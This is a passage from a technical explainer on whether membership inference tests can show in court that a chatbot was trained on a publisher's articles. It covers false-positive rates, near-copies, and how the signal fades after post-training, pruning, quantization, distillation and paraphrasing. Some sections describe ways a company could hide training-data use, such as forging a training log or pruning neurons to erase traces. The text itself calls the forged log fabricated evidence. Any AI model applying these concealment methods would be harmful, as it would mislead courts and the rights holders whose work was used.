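A low p-value would show that the company's account is wrong somewhere, but not necessarily that the articles are missing from the files. For example, the company might have reported three epochs when it really ran five, which would make the chatbot assign a higher probability to all legal news. The expert should also score articles that the company cannot have obtained. If only the publisher's articles stand out, the most likely explanation is that the files omit those articles or near-copies of them. It would also help to fine-tune some copies with the articles added. If the chatbot scores like those copies and unlike the others, the evidence is much stronger, but if the two groups'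 scores overlap, the test cannot settle the matter.

If the company kept its recipe but deleted its files, the expert would have to assemble a pool of similar legal text and train each copy on a random part of it. Jälkö and colleagues show that this makes the test look more certain than it is. Models trained on overlapping parts of the same pool resemble each other too closely, so their scores vary too little. The variance is roughly 1 − N/N₊ times its proper value, where N is the number of texts each model trains on and N₊ is the number in the pool.

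If each model trains on half the pool, the variance is about half what it should be. In the earlier invented example, an article scored 3.1 standard deviations above the average for models that had not trained on it, for a p-value of 0.001. Doubling the variance to correct for this reduces the gap to 2.2 standard deviations and raises the p-value to about 0.014. The correction can overshoot, because some of the variation comes from random seeds and not from the choice of data. Jälkö and colleagues tested it on tabular data and images, so its accuracy for language models is uncertain.

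They can also correct for unequal error rates by applying the single threshold to offline LiRA's z-scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, every article then has the same false-positive rate.

### If the company keeps its files

The publisher can still simulate the fine-tuning with several plausible recipes, as it would to estimate the detection rate, but leave out its articles and count how often the test wrongly accuses the resulting models. Zhang and colleagues anticipate this kind of evidence and argue that a low false-positive rate on models researchers trained themselves shows only that the test works for those models, datasets and texts.

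This criticism is fair, but the simulations still have some value. An expert could include hard cases, such as a chatbot trained heavily on a rival publisher's reports of the same trials, and give the court the highest error rate found. If that rate is 20%, the publisher should drop the test. If it is 0.5% in every case, the company, which alone knows what its data contained, would have to suggest what the expert missed. As in the dispute that Ertan and colleagues modelled, the judge cannot see the training data, so the court could not confirm that any of the simulations resembled it.

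### Innocent explanations of a high score

An error rate covers only the situations the expert simulated. The table lists innocent reasons for a high reference ratio and shows whether each one disappears when the reference is the base checkpoint, the exact saved version of the model the company started from.

| Innocent explanation | Example | Does the base checkpoint remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The article quotes a ruling that the company lawfully used | No, if the ruling was in the fine-tuning data; mostly, if only the base model trained on it |
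| Syndicated copy | The company licensed the same report from a news agency | No, if the copy was in the fine-tuning data; mostly, if only the base model trained on it |
| The base model had already trained on the article | Its developer collected the publisher's free pages | Mostly |
| Contaminated reference | An unrelated reference model trained on the comparison articles but not the disputed ones, so only the comparison articles' ratios fall | Mostly, because the chatbot inherits the checkpoint's training |
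| Domain spillover | The company trained on other legal news | No |
| Unlucky training run | The "bad" model | No |

Comparing against the base checkpoint therefore removes most of the effect of training before fine-tuning, but doesn't help with the effects of fine-tuning itself. The table has "mostly" because fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken traces of earlier training. The checkpoint must also be the one the company started from. If the company used a later release whose developer had added another year of web pages, the ratio will include the effect of those pages.

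Unrelated reference models are a poor substitute. Duan and colleagues tried several on the Pythia models, and most performed poorly.

Quotation is a particular problem for legal publishers. Duan and colleagues found that, in legal documents the Pythia models had not trained on, an average of 62.3% of seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in the training data. The expert can reduce the problem by adding up log-probabilities only for the journalist's own words and keeping the quotations as context.

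Copies are harder to deal with. Liu and colleagues, who ran the experiments on syndicated news, give a formula for the resulting error rate:

FPR = (1 − π) × FPR without copies + π × FPR with copies,

where π is the share of unused articles that have a near-copy in the training data. At the rates they measured, 1% and 99.7%, near-copies of a tenth of the publisher's unused articles would raise the real error rate to about 11%, although the expert had reported 1%.

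The expert could add known copies to the reference models' training data, but would have to find many of them. For an article with eight near-copies, the false-positive rate was 70% when the data included one of them, 19% with two, and 6% with four, close to the intended 5%. Raising the threshold enough to allow for unknown copies was no better, because the test then detected none of the members that had no copies.

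Disclosure would help here, since genuine files would contain the copies and every retrained model would train on them too. On the syndicated news, the scores still separated models trained on both the exact article and its copies from models trained only on the copies, with an AUC of 0.75. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers who lack disclosure and cannot rule out near-copies report only that the model trained on the article or something close to it.

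### How repeatable is LiRA?

LiRA catches fewer members when the company trains its model well. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tested it on classifiers for images and shopping records, using ordinary techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. On one set of images, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA caught 10.3% of members in the original setup and 2.7% with these techniques. It caught 0.5% when the developer also started from a pretrained model, as the chatbot company did. Each step also made the classifier more accurate.

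The researchers also switched to setting the threshold from the reference models instead of using the target model's own training records, which a real claimant would not have. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but for the better-trained classifiers, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied greatly between models. On average, 91% of LiRA's accusations were correct if 10% of the candidates were members, and 67% were correct if 1% were members. For the classifiers that started from a pretrained model, the figures were 71% and 49%.

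Then they repeated the whole procedure twelve times, changing only the random seeds. Only about half of the images that LiRA flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. Over all twelve runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 different images at least once, but only 367 of them, or 7.6%, every time. The ranking of images from most to least detectable was much steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs.

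Part of the disagreement arose because each run also trained new target models, which may have memorised different images. In a lawsuit the chatbot stays the same, so two experts who each built their own reference models should disagree less than this. Their lists could still differ noticeably, and a publisher that named 40 articles would be embarrassed if the company's expert repeated the test and found a different 40. The publisher's expert should repeat the test before naming any articles.

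### How a defendant might refute a finding

The company can check the test's error rate itself, without waiting for the publisher to do so. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a trial in which an investigator gives the judge a list of records that the test has flagged and evidence that its false-positive rate is low. The defendant then produces similar records that everyone agrees were not in the training data. If the test flags many of those too, the judge dismisses the case.

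On one of the image classifiers tested, LiRA's false-positive rate was 0.034% on the investigator's data and roughly 1.1%, about 32 times as high, on similar images from a public collection. The rate for Watson and colleagues' calibrated test rose more than 1,800-fold. Rezaei and Liu compare this with firearm examination. Examiners made false matches 0.02% of the time when the right gun was always among their samples, but 1.5% of the time in a study without that guarantee.

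In the publisher's case, the company could present other outlets' reports of the same hearings. But the company would not clear itself by showing that the test flags those reports too. A model trained on the publisher's article will also give high scores to very similar articles, so the result fits the publisher's accusation as well as an innocent explanation. It undermines the claim that the company used this exact article, but not the claim that it used something very similar. Rezaei and Liu accept that the tests can identify such groups of similar records, and suggest using the tests during an investigation to justify looking for further evidence.

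Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) propose a more aggressive defence in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, in which the developer forges a training log. A model trains on small batches of examples, and each batch changes the weights slightly. For every batch that contained the disputed example, the developer searches for another batch without it that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and records that batch in the log instead. A third party can check each step by starting from the saved weights, applying the listed batch and confirming that the result is close to the next saved weights. The forged log can pass this check even though it omits the disputed example.

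This worked for at least 98.8% of the training examples in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs. It failed for unusual examples because no other batch had the same effect. The company would find it much harder to remove 1,000 articles at once than a single image, and distinctive articles would presumably be the hardest to replace.

A forged log also shows only that the company could have reached nearly the same model without the article. Presenting it as the real log would be fabricating evidence. An expert who only replayed the log would probably miss the forgery, because the substitute batches imitate the article's effect. Retraining on the listed files in a new random order should expose it, since the substitute batches would no longer occur and the article's score should fall.

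## Does the signal survive further training, pruning and compression?

The signal usually survives the post-training that companies routinely do, but it becomes harder to link to a particular article. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 89% of the average effect remained after the full official recipe, while the AUC for single documents fell from 0.767 to 0.697. Long training on other text weakens the signal much further, and removing well-chosen neurons can hide most of it. The evidence on coarse quantization, merging and distillation is limited.

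The chatbot company may train the model further, prune it or compress it for ordinary reasons, such as making its answers more useful or reducing running costs. The publisher will therefore almost never get to test the model as it stood right after it trained on the articles, which is when researchers measured the detection rates of 13% to 38% quoted earlier. Ilić and colleagues, whose LT-MIA is the strongest of those tests, say it remains open whether the signal persists under continued pretraining, direct preference optimization (DPO) or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

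### Why later training wears the trace away

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, analysed a model simple enough to follow by hand. All it does is estimate an average. For each example x, training moves the estimate θ a small fraction η of the way towards x:

θ_new = (1 − η) × θ + η × x.

If two copies of this model start with the same estimate, and one trains on the example v and the other on −v, their estimates then differ by 2ηv. If both then train on the same further examples, each step multiplies the difference by (1 − η), which leaves 2ηv(1 − η)^k after k steps. With η at 0.01, 37% of the difference is left after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

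The later examples are also a random draw, so the estimate keeps wandering, and a tester who doesn't know which examples came later can hardly tell a small leftover shift from the wandering. Jagielski and colleagues proved that the Rényi divergence between the two copies, a measure of how well any test could tell them apart, is at most

(2α/k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where α is a parameter of the measure, Σ describes how the examples vary, and vᵀΣ⁻¹v is large when v is unlike the other examples. The limit shrinks as k grows, and it is looser for an unusual example. If language models behave similarly, the publisher's interview with a retired judge should outlast its notice of holiday hours.

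Experiments on real networks fit this pattern. In an image classifier, difficult examples took longer to fade than easy ones. Examples the model had seen ten times were easier to detect after 20,000 further steps than examples it had seen once were after 200. The researchers also put 20 copies of each canary (a randomly chosen string) in a speech recognition model's training data. Within 10,000 steps of their removal, the canaries became about 330 times harder to guess. In a language model with 110 million weights, canaries of random tokens faded to the level of random guessing within 10,000 steps, but they had barely exceeded it before.

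How much the signal fades depends on how much the tester knows about the training. In an experiment on a small image model, Jagielski and colleagues also gave the tester the whole training set and the exact order of the data. The tester could then repeat the training with and without the disputed example and see which result matched the model. This method identified examples from the fifth epoch with 97% accuracy even after 95 more epochs.

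The OLMo 2 reference model also trained on the same data in the same order, but the documents' scores faded there too. A document's score measures only how predictable that document is, while a full replay compares everything about the two models, so an expert with the company's complete records could in principle detect a use that the reference ratio no longer shows. But graphics processors don't repeat calculations exactly, and the replay experiment used a far smaller model than any chatbot.

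### How fast the trace faded in OLMo 2

Banaei and colleagues saved their model every 1,000 updates and measured the effect on each inserted document at every saved version. The effect fell to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These figures are upper limits because the first measurement came on average 495 updates after the exposure, when some of the effect had presumably already gone.

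During this stage the learning rate fell steadily to zero, so early documents changed the model more than late ones. The signal from documents inserted before update 4,000 peaked at 0.0843 nats per token and kept 21% of that. The signal from documents inserted after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.0217 but kept 82%. Both groups therefore ended near 0.018, and the difference between them is not visible in the finished model. A defence that the company used the articles too long ago for the test to work would have failed here, though it might succeed for a model trained on a different schedule.

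Each update processed about 2.1 million tokens, so the drop to 19% took 25 to 34 billion tokens of other text. Few companies that fine-tune a legal chatbot will train it on that much afterwards. They may well make thousands of updates with smaller batches, but the number of updates alone doesn't reliably predict how much of the effect will remain. The supervised fine-tuning in OLMo 2's post-training recipe took 13,466 updates, and 70% of the effect remained. Its lower learning rate could explain the difference, as could the fact that the traces had already faded for a while before it started.

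### What post-training did to the evidence

Banaei and colleagues applied the official recipe to both the model trained on the inserted documents and its reference. The table covers the documents that the model had trained on once.

| Stage completed | Average effect, nats per token | Spread between pairs (SD) | AUC | Caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.0221 | 0.0309 | 0.767 | 3.8% |
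| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 0.0239 | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 0.0343 | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.0355 | 0.697 | 4.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning shrank the average effect, and DPO restored most of it. But the effect also varied more between pairs of documents, so the AUC kept falling. Post-training also changed which documents showed the signal. The effects on individual pairs before post-training and after reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.32, so an article that stood out in the fine-tuned chatbot may not stand out in the released one.

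Post-training weakens a collection-level claim less. By the formula used earlier, a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power needs about 21 matched pairs after post-training, up from 13. The stricter test, with a 0.1% false-positive rate and 95% power, needs about 75, up from 45.

The types of text that had been easiest to detect lost the most. For short StackExchange posts, the AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while for arXiv papers it rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737. The case for including formulaic court notices in the exhibit is therefore weaker if the company did much post-training. Repetition helped the signal last. When Banaei and colleagues included documents that the model had seen several times, the share detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7.3% to 9.1% over the whole recipe.

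These results depend on a reference model that received exactly the same post-training, with the same data, order and settings, so any effect common to all text cancelled out. A claimant normally lacks such a model. The publisher would be comparing a post-trained chatbot with a base model that had no post-training. Learning to answer in a chatty style could make news prose less probable in general, by an amount that varies from article to article. An expert could first put the base model through a plausible post-training recipe, but would be guessing at the data unless the company disclosed it. Without that step, the expert would have to rely entirely on well-matched comparison articles to correct for the shift.

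### Reinforcement learning on a fine-tuned model

The reinforcement learning in OLMo 2's recipe was gentle, with a very low learning rate and prompts limited to mathematics and instruction-following. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) studies a case closer to the publisher's, in which a company fine-tunes a model on the disputed text and then applies RLHF. In RLHF, a separate reward model scores the answers, and training pushes the main model towards high-scoring answers, while a KL penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its starting point.

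In one study, researchers fine-tuned a Google model with 1.8 billion weights on synthetic Python programs. They counted a program as memorised if the model completed it almost word for word and a model that had never trained on it did not. After fine-tuning, the model had memorised 319 programs. After RLHF on other data, 43% to 47% of these remained memorised, depending on the penalty. The abstract says that a majority of memorised examples stay memorised, which slightly overstates this result.

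In another part of the data, the programs contained invented file paths with people's names. The fine-tuned model reproduced these paths in 54.8% of completions. RLHF with a strong penalty on drift left the figure at 54.8%, a weaker penalty reduced it to 46.8%, and the weakest reduced it to 12.6%. A company can therefore remove much of this memorization by letting the model drift, but that can ruin the model. In a related experiment with the weakest penalty, the model ended up answering every prompt with a single "#".

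Pappu and colleagues also found that memorisation depends on how the text is used. A model fine-tuned directly on one set of programs memorised 17.6% of them, but 0.9% when the programs were used only to train its reward model. If the chatbot company used the publisher's articles only to teach a reward model what good writing looks like, a test of the chatbot would probably find nothing. DPO and similar methods, however, train the main model directly on the preferred texts, and two other models trained with one such method memorised 18% to 20%.

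All of these figures count near-verbatim output. A model can stop reproducing a text and still assign it an unusually high probability, so a membership test might have detected a larger share of the programs after RLHF.

### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained model, usually to make it smaller or faster. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) pruned attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when it predicts the next one. They searched for heads they could remove without lowering the model's performance on a standard test of predicting text, and removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL.

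They then gave the model the first 32 tokens of passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Pruning cut the number of passages it reproduced from 5,540 to 473, a fall of 91.5%, and its predictions on the standard test got slightly better. Across three models and two ways of choosing which heads to remove, verbatim reproduction fell by 44% to 94%. Removing the same number of heads at random reduced reproduction by a similar amount but badly damaged the models.

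*Pruning as a Defense* (2025) also found that simple pruning reduces memorisation, and proposed it as a basis for defending against membership inference. Its measure, like Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's, is whether a model completes training passages verbatim. Verbatim completion is much more fragile than a likelihood signal, because to reproduce 32 tokens exactly, the model has to rank the right token first 32 times in a row. If pruning lowers the probability of one of those tokens from 0.9 to 0.3 and another token overtakes it, the model no longer reproduces the passage, but the passage's mean log-probability falls by only 0.034.

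Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the models' confidence as the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, pruning cut this gap from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised passages, still about twice the gap on other passages (1.86). This suggests that some trace survived the loss of recitation, but it is weak evidence of membership because both groups came from the model's training data and the memorised passages may have been more predictable.

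Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) ran a membership test directly in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, on 5,000 records of invented personal details. They removed up to 3.2% of its neurons, the units inside each layer, and computed the reference ratio against the base model.

They chose the neurons either at random or by using a second model, fine-tuned on the same records with the personal details replaced, to find the neurons that responded to the real details.

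| Neurons removed | Random choice: AUC | Random choice: caught at 1% FPR | Targeted choice: AUC | Targeted choice: caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | 44.7% | 0.952 | 44.7% |
| 0.8% | 0.932 | 31.6% | 0.827 | 11.0% |
| 1.6% | 0.922 | 23.4% | 0.784 | 9.5% |
| 3.2% | 0.873 | 17.5% | 0.725 | 5.7% |

Random pruning better represents what someone would do innocently to save money, and the test still caught 18% to 32% of the records after it. In an earlier review, *SoK: Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to Membership Inference Attacks*, Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024) reached a compatible conclusion, rating pruning as relatively ineffective against membership inference for models that classify tweets and film reviews.

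Targeted pruning is more worrying for a claimant, because a company could use it to hide most of the trace and improve its product at the same time. After losing 1.6% of its neurons, Gemma predicted new text of the same kind better than before. But on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, the same pruning raised Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity on new text about fivefold. The method also looked for names, so it may miss traces of the other words that make up much of an article about a court case.

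The study gives a good reason not to infer the strength of the likelihood signal from how much the model recites, or the reverse. Random pruning of 1.6% of the neurons cut the share of records that the likelihood test detected from 44.7% to 23.4%, but the number of names the researchers could extract from the model's output barely changed, from 474 to 489. When attention heads are removed, by contrast, recitation is the measure that collapses.

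An expert who obtained the weights could partly correct for pruning. Removing a neuron this way leaves a column of zeros, which is easy to spot by comparing the model with its base model. The expert could then zero the same columns in the base model before using it as the reference, so that some of the damage cancels. It would take an experiment to find out whether this restores much of the test's power.

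### Quantization

Storing the weights at 16 bits per number instead of 32 makes almost no difference to the signal. Banaei and colleagues rescored 327 documents at both precisions, and the gap between inserted and held-out documents changed by at most about 2% of the effect they were measuring.

Companies often quantize a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits, and this rounding could erase the trace. For example, if fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.0237 to 0.0241 and the coarser format can store only multiples of 0.01, both values become 0.02 and the change is lost. But a company won't release a quantized chatbot that has lost everything fine-tuning taught it, so many changes must survive. Changes made with LoRA may survive intact if the company keeps the small added matrices separate and at full precision.

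Quantization can also help the claimant. Shaaban and Elmahallawy cite research in which it undid a model's "unlearning" of chosen data, and warn that content they pruned may resurface after quantization or further fine-tuning. The publisher's expert should in any case quantize the reference model the same way as the chatbot, so that quantization affects both scores alike.

### Merging and distillation

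Developers can merge two fine-tuned versions of the same base model by averaging their weights. If the changes are small, an article's gain over the base model is then roughly a weighted average of its gains in the two versions:

r_merged(x) ≈ λ × r_1(x) + (1 − λ) × r_2(x),

where λ is the weight given to the first version. Suppose that only the first version trained on the articles and that λ is one half. In Chen and colleagues' Khan Academy experiment, members gained 0.062 more than non-members on average, so merging would reduce that lead to about 0.031. The second version would also add its own gains, which vary by article for reasons unrelated to membership. If the company merged the fine-tuned chatbot with the plain base model instead, every gain would shrink by the same factor and the ranking of the articles would stay the same. This is only arithmetic, and it breaks down when the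 two versions have drifted far apart.

Distillation is a bigger change, because the company trains a new "student" model on the output of the old "teacher". Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, think it natural that memorisation could pass from teacher to student, since bias that an attacker plants in a teacher can grow stronger in the student. But they say nobody had formally analysed whether memorisation does.

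Whether the signal survives distillation depends largely on the texts the company uses. If it runs the articles through the teacher and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, the student has trained on the articles and the publisher's claim is unchanged. If the student trains only on the teacher's answers to other questions, it learns the subject and style but few articles in detail. SPV-MIA builds its reference model from about 1,000 such answers, and it couldn't have worked so well if they had passed on the traces of individual texts. Millions of answers might pass on more, particularly if the teacher reproduces articles in some of them.

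The table sets out the likely effect of each change on a chatbot that did train on the articles.

| Change after training on the text | Effect on the signal | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long training on other text | Down to 19% of its peak, or less, after 12,000 to 16,000 updates | Good for one model with 1 billion weights; images and speech show similar fading |
| Official OLMo 2 post-training | 89% of the average effect left; AUC down from 0.767 to 0.697 | Good, but the reference had the same post-training |
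| RLHF after fine-tuning | 43% to 47% of memorised programs still recited | Moderate for recitation; open for likelihood tests |
| Removing attention heads | Recitation down 44% to 94% | Good for recitation; no membership test |
| Removing 0.8% to 3.2% of neurons at random | Share caught down from 44.7% to between 17.5% and 31.6% | One model, one synthetic dataset |
| Removing the same share of neurons, chosen to hide personal details | Share caught down to between 5.7% and 11.0% | One model, one synthetic dataset |
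| Storing weights in 16 bits | Almost none | Good |
| Storing weights in 8 or 4 bits | Unknown; could erase small changes or bring back hidden ones | Reasoning, plus indirect evidence from unlearning |
| Merging with another fine-tuned model | Probably diluted in proportion to its share | Arithmetic only |
| Distillation from the chatbot's answers | Probably little left of individual articles | Indirect; not formally analysed as of 2025 |

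## Does the signal survive if the text was paraphrased before training?

Part of the signal survives, and how much depends largely on how intensively the company trained on the paraphrases. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reworded texts and tested it with the originals. After a LoRA fine-tune, the reference-based test identified 3% to 8% of the texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 12% to 20% when the model had trained on the originals. After full fine-tuning, it still identified 75% to 97%.

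The chatbot company could have reworded the publisher's articles to hide that it had used them. It could also have done so for ordinary reasons, since developers often use one model to turn raw text into cleaner prose, or into questions and answers, before training another model on it. Either way, the publisher would be testing with articles that the chatbot had never trained on word for word.

### The prosecutor's problem

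In the game Ertan and colleagues describe, the prosecutor claims that a text was in the training data and offers a score from the model as proof. The accused may transform any text before training as long as its meaning stays the same. The judge must set the threshold above which a score counts as proof. Ertan and colleagues doubt that partial disclosure would help, since the accused could leave documents out or hand over a transformed corpus, and the judge would not know how similar a disclosed text must be to the disputed one to count as a match.

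They conclude that a test must be robust to rewording, and define this as

|A(x; f) − A(T(x); f)| < ε,

where A is the test's score on the suspect model f, x is the disputed text, T is any rewording that preserves its meaning, and ε is a fixed margin. If the score of x is at least ε away from the threshold, x and its paraphrase get the same verdict. Two texts have the same meaning, for this purpose, if a similarity measure exceeds a cut-off and if swapping one for the other in the training data leaves the model about as useful. Ertan and colleagues found that no single cut-off works for every similarity measure.

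This definition compares two texts on one model, but their experiment is closer to the publisher's situation because it compares two models on one text. A test that met the definition literally could also lead to false accusations. If the chatbot had trained on the publisher's report of a hearing, the test would have to give a similar score to a rival's report that made the same points in other words, and the rival could then accuse the company of using a report it had never used.

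### What the experiment found

Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights, for three epochs on texts from five sources: arXiv, Wikipedia, PubMed (medical papers), the technology forum Hacker News and general web pages. They made three versions of the training data:

- the original texts;
- paraphrases that kept headings, citations and similar parts word for word;
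- paraphrases without those parts, and with names, numbers and dates removed.

Three language models each wrote a set of paraphrases, and the results are averages over the three. Every test used original texts, and the non-members were held-out texts from the same sources. One of the nine tests was a control that used only word counts and never queried the model. Its AUC of 0.50 to 0.53 suggests that members and non-members differed little in vocabulary.

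The strongest test was a form of the reference ratio that used another project's model, OpenLLaMA-7B, as the reference. The table gives its range over the five sources.

| Training texts | LoRA: AUC | LoRA: caught at 1% FPR | Full fine-tuning: AUC | Full fine-tuning: caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrases | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% | 0.97–1.00 | 75–97% |
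| Paraphrases without names, numbers and structure | 0.57–0.63 | 1–6% | 0.73–0.93 | 18–60% |

If the company had paraphrased all 1,000 of the publisher's articles and fine-tuned on the paraphrases with LoRA, the test would flag about 30 to 80 of them, compared with 10 if it had used none of the articles. Repeating the LoRA experiment on Pythia-6.9B gave a similar AUC for paraphrases, 0.69 to 0.76.

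Ertan and colleagues put the signal left after full fine-tuning at an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8. That is roughly the average of their tests, most of which use no reference model. Their reference-based test did much better, so their general conclusion applies less well to the kind of test a publisher would probably choose.

The full fine-tuning results probably overstate how well the test would work in practice, though. Those models memorised their data so heavily that even the plain loss attack identified about 99% or more of the original texts, and a company might well stop training before that point.

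Removing names, numbers and dates without rewording anything made little difference. After full fine-tuning on such texts, the reference-based test still caught at least 97% of members. When the texts were only reworded, it caught at least 75%. Detection fell much further when the researchers reworded the text and also removed the details and headings.

Ertan and colleagues also re-examined SOFT, an earlier defence that rewords only the most influential training texts. In SOFT's published results, membership tests performed close to guessing. Ertan and colleagues found that errors in how the official code saved and loaded models had caused it to test the base model, which had never trained on the texts. With corrected code and full fine-tuning, the reference-based test caught 90% of members. An expert on either side of a lawsuit should check that the tested file is the disputed model.

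To test whether the models still learned what the texts were about, Ertan and colleagues asked the LoRA models 325 questions per source and had three other language models grade the answers out of 100. The base model averaged 47.8, models trained on the originals 49.5, those trained on paraphrases 52.8, and those trained on the stripped paraphrases 49.1. The researchers take this as evidence that rewording preserved the useful content, but training on the originals added only 1.7 points over the base model, so the questions barely measured learning from the texts. On Hacker News, the model trained on stripped paraphrases scored below the base model.

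### Positive results and near copies

Ertan and colleagues argue that if rewording can defeat a membership claim, the claim cannot be reliable evidence. This is convincing for negative results. A company that paraphrased the articles and fine-tuned with LoRA would usually pass the test, so passing is weak evidence that a company did not use them. The argument is less convincing for positive results, just as courts still accept fingerprints even though burglars can wear gloves. Rewording makes the test miss real use, but it does not by itself increase the rate of false positives.

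The greater danger for a positive result is that the training data contained another version of the text, because models memorize passages partly through overlapping fragments. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial 100-token passages into a collection of books, ten copies of each, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books for one epoch. A reference-based test had an AUC of 0.90 when all ten copies were identical. The AUC was 0.87 when the other nine copies each had 4 tokens replaced, and 0.68 when they each had 32 replaced. With a single copy it was 0.59, so even copies with about a third of their tokens changed made the original easier to detect.

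*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) also supports this conclusion. In highly repetitive datasets, counts of exact and approximate duplicates accounted for most of what fine-tuned models memorised.

Paraphrases that share almost no wording with the original can leave a much weaker signal. Liu and colleagues, who ran the experiments on syndicated news, applied a loss test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate to articles that the model had not trained on. The test flagged 88% of them when the model had seen ordinary near-duplicates once in training, but only 10% when it had seen paraphrases once. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 for several epochs on paraphrases of short news articles, the scores of the originals separated those models from models trained on neither version with an AUC of 0.89. Overlapping words seem to carry most of the signal after one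 exposure, but with repetition the model's scores also reflect shared meaning.

The second result would help a publisher whose articles a company had reworded before training, but it would equally hurt a company that had trained for several epochs on a rival outlet's own account of the same events.

Such texts are also hard to rule out beforehand. Banaei and colleagues warn that their search of OLMo 2's earlier training data may have missed heavily paraphrased overlaps.

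### Could a better test recover the signal?

OpenLLaMA-7B is a poor reference for a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B, and a model closer to the suspect should be a better one. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics problems in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*. They fine-tuned Tulu 2, itself a fine-tune of Llama 2, and used Llama 2 as the reference. With Olympiad problems split at random into members and non-members, the AUC was 0.703 when the model had trained on the original wording and 0.601 when it had trained on paraphrases. With problems from the AIME, an American school competition, the AUC fell from 0.678 to 0.584. The AIME members dated from 2021 to 2024 and the non-members from 2025, so the difference in dates may have affected those two figures.

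In both cases, paraphrasing removed about half of the test's advantage over guessing. The loss was similar in Ertan and colleagues' LoRA experiment, where the average AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.71. A closer reference therefore does not seem to protect the signal from paraphrasing, although Llama 2 was still a step further from the suspect than Tulu 2 would have been.

Yin and colleagues had more success by training the suspect model further. They give the model the beginning of each candidate text and reward it for producing an ending close to the real one. The model also earns the reward for matching endings from other texts, which limits how much it can learn about the real ending during the test. Texts from the original training data tend to become easier to reconstruct than others. On the Olympiad problems, the AUC was 0.705 for the original wording and 0.685 for paraphrases, and on the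 AIME problems it was 0.859 and 0.862.

This is the most promising result for a claimant whose text was reworded, but the publisher would need the chatbot's weights to use it. Yin and colleagues report only the AUC, not how many texts the method catches at a low false-positive rate. They are less concerned about false positives because they count paraphrases as members. That makes sense when checking whether exam questions leaked into a model's training data, but not when deciding whether a company broke a licence.

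Ertan and colleagues left out SPV-MIA, which builds a reference from the suspect model's own output, because its calibration raises separate questions about robustness and admissibility. Their nine tests also did not include WBC, EZ-MIA or LT-MIA. A reference trained on the chatbot's output might subtract the style of the paraphrases and leave a cleaner signal, or it might learn some of their phrases and weaken the signal further.

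Pooling over a collection looks more promising in theory. Ertan and colleagues tested only single documents and treat collection-level tests as a separate problem, but their AUCs allow a rough estimate of what pooling could do. If the score gaps between members and matched non-members are normally distributed, the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps is Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. The earlier formula then gives the number of matched pairs needed. For the OLMo 2 experiment, with an AUC of 0.767, the estimate is 12 pairs, close to the 13 that Banaei and colleagues found. The table shows the estimates for the average AUCs from the LoRA experiment.

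| Training texts | Average AUC | Pairs for 5% FPR, 80% power | Pairs for 0.1% FPR, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.88 | 5 | 16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.71 | 22 | 78 |
| Paraphrases without names, numbers and structure | 0.60 | 105 | 380 |

By this arithmetic, a publisher with 1,000 articles could detect the use of its collection even after thorough rewording. But it would need hundreds of matching articles that were not used in training, and the weaker the signal, the more accurate the match has to be.

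The prosecutor could also write many paraphrases of the disputed text and combine their scores, since one of them might resemble the company's version. Ertan and colleagues leave this idea for future work. The closest evidence, from Duan and colleagues, is discouraging. They had GPT-4 paraphrase texts that the Pythia models had trained on, and at strict thresholds the membership tests mostly classified the paraphrases as non-members. However, those tests barely detected the originals either, so the idea may still work on a fine-tuned model.

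The expert would have to combine the scores carefully. Suppose the expert tries 50 paraphrases of each article and reports the highest score. If each paraphrase has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the chances are independent, 39% of unused articles will produce at least one false alarm. Averaging the scores would avoid most of this problem. In either case, the expert should put the comparison articles through the same procedure.

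A publisher could also mark its texts before publication. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.864 for marked texts even after complete paraphrasing.

### Does using a paraphrase count as using the article?

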